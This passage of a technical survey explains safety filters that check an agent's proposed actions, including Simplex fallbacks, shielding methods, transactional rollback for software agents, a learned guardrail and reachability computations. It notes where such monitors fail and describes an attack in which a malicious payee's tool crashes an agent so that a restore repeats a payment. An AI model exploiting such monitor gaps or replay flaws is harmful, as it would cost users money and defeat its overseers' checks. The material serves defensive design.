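The check also needs a correct model. If the brakes sometimes deliver 1 instead of 2, a check that assumes perfect hard braking can approve actions that lead to a crash. Adding this fault to the model shrinks the hard fallback's recoverable set from 62 states to 55. Simulating continuous motion at separate moments also leaves gaps, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest closing them with finer time steps or a safety margin. If the model is learned from data, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026)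 allows each step a small chance of error and adds these chances up to bound the risk of the whole run.

The terminal set must be invariant, meaning that the fallback can keep the system in it indefinitely. A parked car meets this condition. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers use circles that it can fly repeatedly, and spacecraft designers use safe orbits. A circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, so the circle only gives people time to intervene.

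Finally, the fallback must be able to run at every step. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating-system fault crashes the fallback controller or the switching logic. A software agent can cause the same problem by revoking the credentials that an undo command needs.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers were using this arrangement outside AI in the 1990s. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories upgrade their control software without stopping production. One plant they describe never adopted a proven improvement because the last change to its control code had shut down the whole process. Running copies on three computers and taking a majority vote does not help. If only one machine is upgraded, the other two outvote it, and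 if two are upgraded, a faulty upgrade wins the vote.

The Simplex architecture lets a new, unproven controller run under the supervision of trusted software. For equipment that is unsafe when it stops, the architecture adds a safety unit with its own controller. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

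Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that it is enough to check that the simple controller can handle the state after a complex controller's command, without deciding whether the command is correct. For example, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the Boeing 747's control laws, which have been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

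The unproven controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

After an intervention, there must be a rule for when to return control to the agent. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep the fallback running until a release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the system is back in a safe set. The induction holds for both, since the check tests the agent's next proposal anyway. But switching back and forth can make a machine unstable, so *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the fallback to run for a minimum time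 before control returns.

The original architecture needs a fallback controller that has been proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by storing plans. At each step, the fallback controller supplies a sequence of commands that begins with the agent's proposal. A decision module simulates the sequence and stores it if the system stays safe throughout, including when the last command is repeated forever. If the next sequence fails this test or arrives too late, the module carries out the rest of the stored one. The induction is now over stored plans, so it holds even if the fallback controller is a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes.

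A module that rejects every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the agent keeps full control. Each of its commands must leave a safe plan available, the fallback controller must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the module must recognise it. In one of their simulations, neural networks flew F-16s across a circle, and two aircraft collided. With stored plans, all 15 aircraft crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

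### Three filters that share a fallback

The three robotics filters that Kim and colleagues compare all need a fallback and a terminal set. Two of them simulate a trajectory in which the agent's policy runs for a time T_S and then the fallback runs for T_B. The trajectory is valid if it avoids failure and ends in the terminal set.

Model predictive shielding tests only one value of T_S, the update interval Δt. If the trajectory is valid, the agent acts; otherwise, the fallback acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced this method for learned policies about which nothing is known. When the update interval is one step of the agent, the method is the same as the four-step procedure above.

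The second filter, gatekeeper, searches for the longest valid T_S up to a horizon T_H. The agent keeps control if gatekeeper finds any valid T_S greater than zero.

A backup control barrier function computes the command closest to the agent's that satisfies constraints on how fast the safety margin along the simulated fallback path may shrink. The fallback shapes these constraints, but the robot never switches to it. In theory there are infinitely many constraints, one for every moment on the path, so in practice engineers impose a finite sample. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) works out conditions under which a finite number is enough.

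Model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper, because both use the same trajectories and the same validity test, and the interval Δt is one of the times that gatekeeper tries. Gatekeeper therefore accepts every proposal that model predictive shielding accepts. It also accepts some that model predictive shielding rejects, because the fallback sometimes works only after the agent has followed its proposal for longer than Δt. Kim and colleagues prove a weaker relation for backup barrier functions. If the barrier filter would leave the agent's action unchanged in a state and in all nearby recoverable states, gatekeeper would also leave it unchanged in that state.

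Suppose the car's fallback is gentle braking, and the agent is about to speed up at d = 9, v = 3 and then brake by 2 twice. Model predictive shielding simulates the agent's first action, which takes the car to d = 5, v = 4, followed by gentle braking. The simulated car hits the wall, so the filter rejects the action. But gatekeeper also simulates switching to gentle braking after two of the agent's actions, when the car is at d = 3, v = 2. Gentle braking from there needs only 1 unit of distance, so gatekeeper accepts the action.

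This acceptance depends on the agent's second action. At d = 5, v = 4, gentle braking no longer works, and if the agent holds its speed there, the fallback cannot save the car. Kim and colleagues can avoid this problem because their filter simulates the same policy that later drives the robot. A language model that picks its actions partly at random may not take the actions a check predicted, so the check would have to store those actions and be ready to carry them out itself.

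Kim and colleagues tested the filters in two simulated scenarios with moving obstacles. In the first, a robot has to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly comes through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback drives to a pocket in the side wall and waits. In the second, a car follows a clear motorway lane and its fallback changes to an empty lane farther over, with another vehicle in the lane between. The figures are averages over five trials:

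| Scenario | Filter | Agent's command kept | Goal reached | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms |
| Motorway | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Motorway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 ms |
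| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.63 ms |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and the robot never got through. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then left, because the filter could verify that a later retreat would still work. On the motorway, the agent's own lane stayed clear, so every lane change was unnecessary. Testing the candidate times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway to 1.30 ms.

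Both scenarios suit gatekeeper because the fallback is awkward to start now and easier to start later. Gatekeeper's advantage nearly disappears if the horizon is too short or the candidate times are too far apart, and all three filters perform worse with a poor fallback.

Designers can also reduce how much each refusal sets back the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the recoverability test but replaces a refused action with a planned one that makes progress on the task and leads only to recoverable states.

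### What a software agent can fall back on

A designer of a software check has to begin with the terminal set. A suitable resting state is one in which no process is still running, nobody is waiting for a step that will never come, and no harm builds up with time. There are four common ways to try to get there:

| Fallback | What it requires | What it does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The current state is harmless to leave as it is | Half-finished tasks |
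| Undo | Each action has a reverse that still works | Disclosed information |
| Restore a snapshot | The snapshot holds everything that matters | Changes on other people's systems |
| Hand over to a person | The state stays safe until the person acts | Emergencies faster than the person |

Halting, which Baheri and Wei's certificate relies on, is the easiest fallback to build. Undoing is less common, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability. The survey separates three jobs that people lump together: reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a partly finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. An agent might be able to do one of these but not the others.

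A check based on undoing would approve a tool call only if the undo still works after the call. *POLAR* (2026) comes close by deriving a sequence of tool calls that should reverse the proposed one. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes POLAR as rejecting calls that fall below a reversibility threshold. But POLAR tests the reversing sequence against the current state and does not fully simulate the state after the call. In the car example, this would be like testing the brakes at d = 9 before speeding up, when they should be tested in the state the car would reach afterward.

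Undo options can also expire. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language, proposes that every service return an undo context with its reply, stating how to reverse the action and by when. If one service calls others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole chain. Reversal may also be incomplete, since a cloud provider might undo an action but keep the payment. Because of the deadlines, the system can leave the recoverable set while the agent does nothing, so the check must also test waiting as a proposed action.

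Someone has to specify which actions are reversible. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* notes that the standard includes a warning against trusting these labels unless the provider is trustworthy. If a label is wrong, a check that relies on it has a wrong world model, and the induction fails.

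### Restoring, compensating and holding back

Rewinding an agent's conversation does not undo its actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that deleting turns from a prompt reverses neither a file write nor a request already sent, whereas system checkpoints restored local files where rewinding had failed. Deleted text can also continue to affect the agent. Servers that run language models often keep intermediate results, known as KV state, to save computation. When this state remained after an aborted branch, it changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the deleted text was no longer in the request to the model.

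Restoring an agent from a snapshot can also repeat an action that cannot be undone. In an attack described in *ACRFence* (2026), a malicious payee controls one of the agent's tools and makes the agent crash right after it pays. The system restores the agent from a snapshot taken before the payment. The agent then writes the request again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. To prevent repeated effects, ACRFence logs irreversible ones and checks the log after a restore.

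When a snapshot can't undo a change, a system can use compensating actions, such as refunding a payment. POLAR describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has a separate undo agent with a stack of executed actions. Planarian combines local snapshots with compensating actions for remote changes. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Planarian assumes that these actions exist and succeed, which is like assuming that a car's brakes work.

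*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects of the agent's actions instead. The system wraps a whole task in a transaction, a group of steps that take effect together or not at all. File changes go into a shadow copy, which the agent reads as if it were the real workspace. Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system examines the combined result, including which outputs derive from secret data. It then either commits the transaction, which applies the file changes and releases the outbox, or discards everything.

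Before the commit, discarding is a fallback that works from any state within the system's reach, so the agent can explore freely. Chen and colleagues measured it on five scripted tasks in which an agent makes a bad step, with 15 trials in all:

| Method | Median rollback time | Leftover file differences | Task could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
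| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Many coding agents already use Git, a version-control system. Its restore and reset commands left behind files Git was not tracking, and even the thorough version failed the task in which the agent had changed file permissions.

Chen and colleagues also ran 45 risky workflows that combine several tools. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around dangers that only show up across several steps, which Cordon is designed to find, so this result is less impressive than it appears. When every request was approved, the average task took 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.55. On two standard benchmarks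 of harmless tasks, the agent did as well with Cordon as without it.

This fallback works only until the commit. Cordon cannot retract a sent message, and its guarantees exclude tools whose effects it cannot observe. If the agent needs a reply before it can continue, it has to commit the message first. A long task then becomes a series of smaller transactions separated by irreversible steps, each of which needs its own check.

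### When stopping halfway does harm

*UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 36 workflows and 36 faults from eight business domains, measures how well an agent recovers from faults separately from how well it does the task. In one type of fault, a payment service takes the money but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent halts, the customer may have paid for an order that was never placed, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

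Other tasks have the same problem. An agent moving a database to a new server may have switched off the old server before the new one is ready. An agent rotating passwords may have changed the password on the server but not in the programs that use it. In both cases, halting is safe before the task starts or after it finishes, when the system's state is harmless, but not partway through.

The designer can use a fallback that completes the task. For the password change, a short, tested script could update the remaining programs without the agent. The check then approves the first step only if the script could finish from every intermediate state, so any refusal comes at the start instead of halfway through.

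The order of the steps also matters, because an agent that prepares and tests the new server before switching over can halt safely at almost any point. Retrying a payment is a safe fallback if the request carries an idempotency key, a fixed label that makes the service treat a repeated request as the same one. The check has to store the key outside the agent, since an agent restored from a snapshot may otherwise generate a new one.

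Sometimes nobody can tell how far a task has got. If Cordon crashes while a command is partly executed, it sends the transaction to a person for review. This is sensible for files in a shadow copy because they can wait. For anything that gets worse with time, the designer needs a holding pattern, like the aircraft's circle. For example, the old server could keep running until somebody has looked at the new one.

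### A fallback that a model learns

Writing a fallback by hand is hard when the agent works from a long text and the right escape depends on the details, so Pandya and colleagues train one. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with one billion parameters that reads the same description of the situation as the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards, but ReGuard's training maximises the smallest safety margin that will occur at any later time. The margin can be, for example, the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in the budget.

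The result is a function Q(z, a), where z is the model's internal representation of what it has read. Q estimates the smallest future margin if the agent takes action a now and the learned fallback takes over afterward. If Q is positive, ReGuard lets the agent's action through. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest Q. Because the monitor and the fallback come from the same function, the monitor can learn to intervene while this fallback still has time to work.

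Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard in three simulated domains. In the driving task, it reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs when it chose every action, and failed in 18.8 per cent. A comparison policy that could see the true state of the world reached the goal in 85.2 per cent. They also tested five general-purpose models that were only prompted to act as a guardrail. The best of these, GPT-5 with minimal thinking, reached the goal in 39.5 per cent. When ReGuard filtered the actions of three other agents, it gave the highest success rate with each one.

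ReGuard's monitor refused only 1 per cent of the actions after which the best recovery policy could have kept the car safe, but it approved 44 per cent of the actions after which its own fallback failed. It therefore overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. The induction proof requires every approved action to lead to a recoverable state, and this monitor doesn't meet that requirement.

In the shopping task with the $50 budget, ReGuard kept to the budget for seven of the eight starting carts (87.5 per cent), compared with five (62.5 per cent) for an unguarded Llama model with eight billion parameters. GPT-4o, without special training, also kept to the budget for seven.

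The third domain is closer to handing over to a person, because the guardrail can only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its interventions cut the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. When the driver would listen only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell only from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. ReGuard received the correct steering action in its prompt, so these failures mostly reflect the difficulty of getting someone to act on good advice in time. A designer who plans to hand over to a person should not assume that the person will do what the check recommends.

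ReGuard has no proof of safety, and its training needs a reliable simulator. If such a simulator is also available while the agent runs, the designer can add the test from Black-Box Simplex. ReGuard would propose a complete escape plan, and a separate program would simulate the plan and store it before allowing the agent's action. For the shopping agent, this program would only have to subtract the prices of the items in the plan from the cart total and compare the result with $50.

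## Computing the states from which safety can be kept for good

A fallback policy protects only the states from which it avoids failure, so a check with a better fallback can let the agent do more. No fallback can protect more than the set of all states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. Braking by 2 protects this whole set in the car example. For most systems, nobody knows the best fallback beforehand, so the designer has to compute the set itself.

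A set of states K is controlled invariant if every state s in K has at least one action a for which every next state in T(s, a) is also in K. The viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant set that contains no failure states. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) takes this definition from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and co-workers developed. Aubin (2011) gives an algorithm for computing the kernel in *Viability Theory*. Control engineers study the same sets because they need to keep machines within limits, and Blanchini (1999) surveys their work in *Set invariance in control*. According to *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a system can satisfy its constraints at all times if and only if its state lies in a controlled invariant set.

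### Deleting states until nothing changes

If the number of states is finite, a short procedure finds the kernel:

1. Let K contain every state outside the failure set.
2. Find the states in K that have no action leading only to states in K.
3. Delete them from K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing to delete.

The procedure must end, because every round except the last removes at least one state.

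For the car, K starts with all 65 states, written here as (d, v). In the first round, the procedure deletes the three doomed states, (0, 3), (0, 4) and (1, 4). In the second round, it looks for states whose only remaining actions lead to one of these three. It finds none, because braking by 2 always brings the speed down to 2 or less, and the deleted states have speeds of 3 and 4. The procedure stops with 62 states.

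Sometimes a formula gives the kernel directly. If the shopping agent with the $50 budget has r removals left, its state is safe exactly when removing the r most expensive items would bring the total to $50 or less. Suppose the total is $70, the most expensive item costs $25 and one removal is left. The state is safe, since $70 − $25 = $45. A check using this formula would reject removing a $5 item instead, because that would leave a total of $65 and no removals, which is a doomed state.

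### Why no larger set is safe

The procedure's result K is controlled invariant, since otherwise there would be another state to delete. An agent that starts in K can therefore stay there forever.

K is the largest such set because it contains every controlled invariant set S without failures. All of S is in K at the start. If all of S is still in K before some round, each state in S has an action that leads only to states in S, and so only to states in K. That round therefore deletes nothing from S. By induction, no round deletes a state from S.

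It remains to show that K contains every state from which safety is possible. Let W be the set of states from which some continuation is safe. After the first action of a safe continuation, the rest is still safe, so every state that action can lead to is also in W. W is therefore controlled invariant and must lie inside K. *Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026) expresses the same fact in terms of order theory: the kernel is the greatest fixed point of an operator on sets and equals the union of all controlled invariant sets.

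The kernel also gives the best permission list. In each state s of K, the list allows exactly the actions a for which all of T(s, a) lies in K. This list is safe because every state in K has a permitted action and no permitted action leaves K. If another check allows an action that could lead outside K, it cannot guarantee safety whatever it refuses later, because no continuation from there is safe against everything the world model allows. Any check that guarantees safety can therefore allow only actions on the kernel's list, which is why control engineers call the list least restrictive.

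For the car, the least restrictive list allows the same 218 proposals as the hard-braking check. A one-step check would allow nine more, all of which lead to doomed states.

Removing actions from a safe list can make it unsafe. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) notes that every workable constraint on actions is part of the kernel's list, but not every part of that list is a workable constraint. At (2, 4), for instance, the only permitted action is to brake by 2. If a designer bans hard braking because passengers dislike it, no permitted action is left in this state. The designer then has to run the deletion procedure again without that action.

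### Brakes that sometimes fail

The procedure also works for the faulty brakes, where braking by 2 sometimes reduces the speed by only 1, because T(s, a) can already contain several next states, and all of them must be in K. With this fault it takes three rounds:

| Round | States deleted | States left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3), (0, 4), (1, 4), (2, 4) | 59 |
| 2 | (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 4) | 56 |
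| 3 | (5, 4) | 55 |

The 55 remaining states are the same ones from which gentle braking can stop the car, because 1 is now the most braking that is guaranteed.

If the brakes in fact always work, the new list rules out 28 of the 218 safe proposals, or about 13 per cent. Ten of these are in the seven states that the fault removed from the kernel, and a car that starts in the smaller kernel never reaches those states.

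The computation removes the state (5, 4) last because the car crashes from there only if hard braking falls short three times in a row. If each application of the brakes independently had a one-in-ten chance of falling short, the probability of three shortfalls in a row would be one in a thousand. The worst-case test does not take probabilities into account, so it treats (5, 4) the same as (1, 4), where a crash is certain.

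*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) calls this worst-case version the viability kernel. It judges a filter's conservatism mainly by the size of its safe set, which can be no larger than the kernel. But the kernel depends on which disturbances the designer includes in the model. If a car's kernel is computed for dry roads, it includes states from which the car can't be kept safe on ice, but a kernel computed for ice makes the car drive very slowly even when the roads are dry.

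### Replacing the set with a safety margin

Real distances and speeds are not whole numbers, so there are infinitely many states and nobody can delete them one by one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the yes-or-no question with a number. Let ℓ(s) be the current safety margin, which is negative in the failure set. For the car, ℓ is the distance d. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent acts as well as possible from now on. (V stands for a margin here, whereas V_k in the certificate by Baheri and Wei was a risk.)

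For a system that moves in steps, with f(s, a) as the next state, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

So the smallest margin occurs either now or somewhere along the best course from here. If the world can choose a disturbance w after the agent has acted, the last term becomes

max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)).

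The kernel is the set of states where V ≥ 0. A computer can start with V = ℓ and apply the equation repeatedly. After k rounds, the states with V ≥ 0 are exactly those left after k rounds of deletion.

With perfect brakes, the car's value is its distance minus the distance it covers under hard braking, so V(5, 4) = 5 − 2 = 3 and V(1, 4) = 1 − 2 = −1. With unreliable brakes, V(5, 4) = 5 − 6 = −1.

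In continuous time, the state x changes at a rate f(x, u) that depends on the control u. With τ as the time remaining, the equation becomes

min { ℓ(x) − V, H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂τ } = 0, with V = ℓ at τ = 0,

where H(x, p) = max over u of p · f(x, u). Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, use the worst-case form, in which H is the maximum over u of the minimum over disturbances. The gradient ∇V gives the direction in which V rises fastest, so H is the fastest rate at which any control can raise V.

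Hobbs and colleagues compute the kernel for a continuous car that can slow down by at most 1 unit of speed per unit of time. The highest safe speed at distance d is √(2d). The corresponding value is V = d − v²/2, the distance minus the stopping distance. If the acceleration is u, V changes at the rate −v − vu. Full braking (u = −1) makes this rate −v + v = 0, and no other allowed acceleration makes it higher, so V stays constant under the best control, as the equation requires.

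### What the grid costs

Most systems have no such formula, so engineers compute V at the points of a grid and interpolate. With 51 points for each state variable and four bytes for each value, the table grows like this:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,601 | 10 kilobytes |
| 3 | 132,651 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 4 | 6.8 million | 27 megabytes |
| 6 | 17.6 billion | 70 gigabytes |
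| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 480 petabytes |

Many drone models need at least ten variables, but grid solvers handle at most about six. Software agents have a similar problem because each added yes-or-no predicate doubles the number of states. Baheri and Wei's four predicates make 16 states, so the deletion procedure is trivial, but 30 predicates would make over a billion.

Computing V on a grid is now fast for small systems. Earlier methods took minutes to hours per case, so engineers computed V once and the robot looked up the stored values while running. Weekly and Bayen solved a three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. At that speed, a robot can recompute its safe set whenever the wind or the road changes. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51. The finer grid has about seven times as many points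 and needs shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen say that their solver does not change the exponential growth in computation as variables are added.

Rounding to a grid can also make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose the whole-number car is really at distance 1.6 with speed 4. A check that rounds the distance to 2 looks up (2, 4), which is in the kernel, but the car covers 2 units under hard braking and crashes. Rounding down to 1 would have avoided this, but it would also make the check refuse some safe actions. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) explains that the usual grid algorithm converges to the true kernel as the spacing shrinks. On any actual grid, though, the algorithm guarantees an inner approximation only for an extended version of the dynamics. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control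 Systems* (2025) notes that the computed kernel may therefore contain unsafe states. Its own method never counts an unsafe state as safe, whatever the grid spacing, but it still needs a grid.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid by describing a safe set with a formula. The designer proposes a function b and takes the states where b ≥ 0 as the safe set, which must not contain any failure. In discrete time, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give this condition on an action a:

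b(f(s, a)) − b(s) ≥ −α(b(s)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. The next value of b is then at least b(s) − α(b(s)), which is never negative, so the system stays in the set. If α(r) = γr, the margin b may shrink by at most the fraction γ in one step. The filter computes the action closest to the agent's proposal among those that satisfy the condition, and it only has to predict one step ahead.

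For the whole-number car with perfect brakes, b can be the value V. With γ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be in the kernel, so the filter accepts all 218 safe proposals. With γ = ½, it accepts 188 of them and refuses 30, a conservatism of about 14 per cent. For example, it refuses speeding up at (9, 3) because that would reduce b from 8 to 3, less than half its current value. Designers accept such refusals because a small γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly, before full braking is the only option left.

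In continuous time, the condition limits the rate of change of b to at least −α(b). For the continuous car with b = d − v²/2, this works out as

u ≤ −1 + α(b)/v.

At the edge of the kernel, b is 0 and the car must brake fully. Further inside, the filter permits a wider range of commands. For many machines, including this car, the condition is linear in the control, so finding the nearest permitted command is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve at every step.

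Finding b takes most of the computation. Schoellig and colleagues note that a barrier function takes less computation to obtain than a Hamilton-Jacobi solution, but that it usually covers only part of the kernel and is generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems. Once the designer has either function, using it takes little computation.

### How a barrier function can certify a doomed state

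The condition is useful only if the machine can always carry out an action that satisfies it. Cohen and colleagues define barrier functions with unlimited controls for simplicity, and note that their results extend to convex limits. If a designer uses the simple definition for a machine with limited braking, the certificate may not guarantee safety, because the condition may require harder braking than the machine can manage.

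For the continuous car, let b = d − c·v², where c is any positive number. If the car could brake arbitrarily hard, every such b would be a valid barrier function, because hard enough braking would always satisfy the condition. Suppose c = ⅛. At distance 2 and speed 4, b is 2 − 16/8 = 0, so the state counts as safe. To keep b from falling, the car would have to brake at a rate of 4, but its brakes deliver at most 1. At that rate it needs 8 units to stop and has only 2, so the state is doomed.

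When the car is in such a state, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Li and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee then fails, and that designers often make hand-built functions very cautious to prevent this. The remedy is to consider only the controls the machine has, and to prove that in every state with b ≥ 0 at least one of them satisfies the condition. The set of these states is then controlled invariant, so it contains no doomed state.

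Another mistake is to leave out a condition of Nagumo's theorem. Engineers often quote the theorem as a guarantee that a system stays in the set if b is not decreasing wherever b = 0. Cohen and colleagues stress that b must also have a nonzero slope at the edge of the set. With b = d³, the rate of change of b is −3d²v, which is 0 at the wall for any speed, so the test would pass a car that is driving straight through the wall.

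### Learned safe sets

For systems too large for a grid, researchers train neural networks to approximate V. DeepReach, an early and widely used method, trains a network until it nearly satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. The network's errors can exclude safe states from the learned set, which makes the check more conservative, or include unsafe states, which invalidates the guarantee.

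Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that the second kind of error is built into this training. If there are no disturbances and a function satisfies the equation almost everywhere, with the right starting values, it is never below the true V and may be above it. They train a network W on two inequalities instead:

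- W ≤ ℓ everywhere.
- H(x, ∇W) − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0.

If both hold, every state with W ≥ 0 is safe for the time remaining. Under the control derived from W, W never decreases, and the margin ℓ is always at least W, so ℓ stays at or above zero. Training then makes W as large as possible subject to these inequalities.

They tested the network on a simulated vehicle with three state variables, for which a grid solver could compute the true safe set. Across nine arrangements of obstacles, the network found between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent of that set on average. It labelled no unsafe state as safe, within the accuracy of the grid, and caused no collisions. Each of the six competing methods had at least one of these failures. The network reads at most six obstacles at once and merges any others, and it had failures in three more crowded arrangements.

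On a drone with ten state variables, the network's collision rate ranged from 0.004 to 0.16 per cent, compared with 0.10 to 13.2 per cent for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. Among dense obstacles, it classified only 79 per cent of a reference set of safe states as safe, compared with 99.7 per cent for DeepReach. Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee, because training penalises violations of the second inequality but cannot rule them out.

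Low error rates do not necessarily mean that the boundary of the set is right. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, compared their method with DeepReach and two of its successors on a 13-variable drone and an artificial 40-variable system with a known solution. They measured how many of the states that each network called safe led to failure under the network's own control. For the 40-variable system, they also cut 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space and checked whether the boundary had the right number of curves in each:

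| Method | False-safe, 13 variables | False-safe, 40 variables | Slices with a wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.20% | 2.53% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% |

MPC-DeepReach had the lowest false-safe rates but also the most slices with a wrong boundary. In some slices it put every state in the same class. Such slices make up a tiny part of a 40-dimensional space, so random test states almost never land in them. But a filter intervenes at the boundary, and an agent that pushes against its limits spends much of its time there.

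A designer can also settle for a statistical guarantee. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained networks for systems with up to 80 state variables. For a 13-variable drone flying through a gate, their network classed only 3.73 per cent of the state space as safe, because failure is unavoidable from most random starting states. They then raised the threshold on V and tested random states until they could certify, with at most a 10⁻¹⁰ probability of error, that at most 1 per cent of the remaining set leads to failure. The certified set still covered 3.65 per cent of the state space, while no part of the set from either of the two competing methods could be certified.

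The same method, trained on overhead images of the track, protected a simulated racing car from a poorly tuned driver. The car had no collisions in 50 trials with the filter, but crashed in about half of the trials without it.

The drone's certificate covers states drawn at random, but an agent chooses which states it visits. The proof that a system can stay in the kernel fails if even one state there lacks a safe action. An agent that gains speed by going near the boundary may reach the bad 1 per cent of states far more often than random testing does.

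These learned sets also cover only a limited time, as if the deletion procedure had been stopped after a fixed number of rounds. With the unreliable brakes, stopping after two rounds would have left (5, 4) in the car's safe set.

If the learned set is too large, a designer can repair it by deleting more states. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) applies the Hamilton-Jacobi update only around where the learned function is wrong. If the repair converges, it yields the largest controlled invariant set inside the learned one. It can't add back safe states that the network left out, so the designer should start from a network whose set is too large. The repair also uses a grid, which limits it to systems with few variables.

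## Planning a new escape route at every step

A predictive safety filter plans an escape only from the current state, so it needs neither a fixed fallback nor the full viability kernel. It searches for any sequence of actions that begins with the agent's proposed action and ends somewhere safe. If it finds none, it carries out the action closest to the proposed one that can begin a sequence that ends somewhere safe.

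Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) developed the filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* so that a learning algorithm could practise on a machine without breaking it. The method comes from model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from the new state.

### The optimisation problem

Let s be the current state, p the agent's proposal and f(s, a) the next state according to the model. The filter chooses a plan of N actions a₀, …, a_{N−1}, which leads through the states s₀, …, s_N. It minimises the distance ‖p − a₀‖ subject to five constraints:

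1. s₀ = s
2. s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i) at every step
3. a_i is in U at every step
4. s_i is outside F at every step
5. s_N is in S_f

The first two constraints require the plan to start at the machine's current state and follow the model. U is the set of actions the machine can carry out, F is the failure set, and S_f is the terminal set, in which every plan must end. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a constraint that keeps the plan in regions where the model is accurate.

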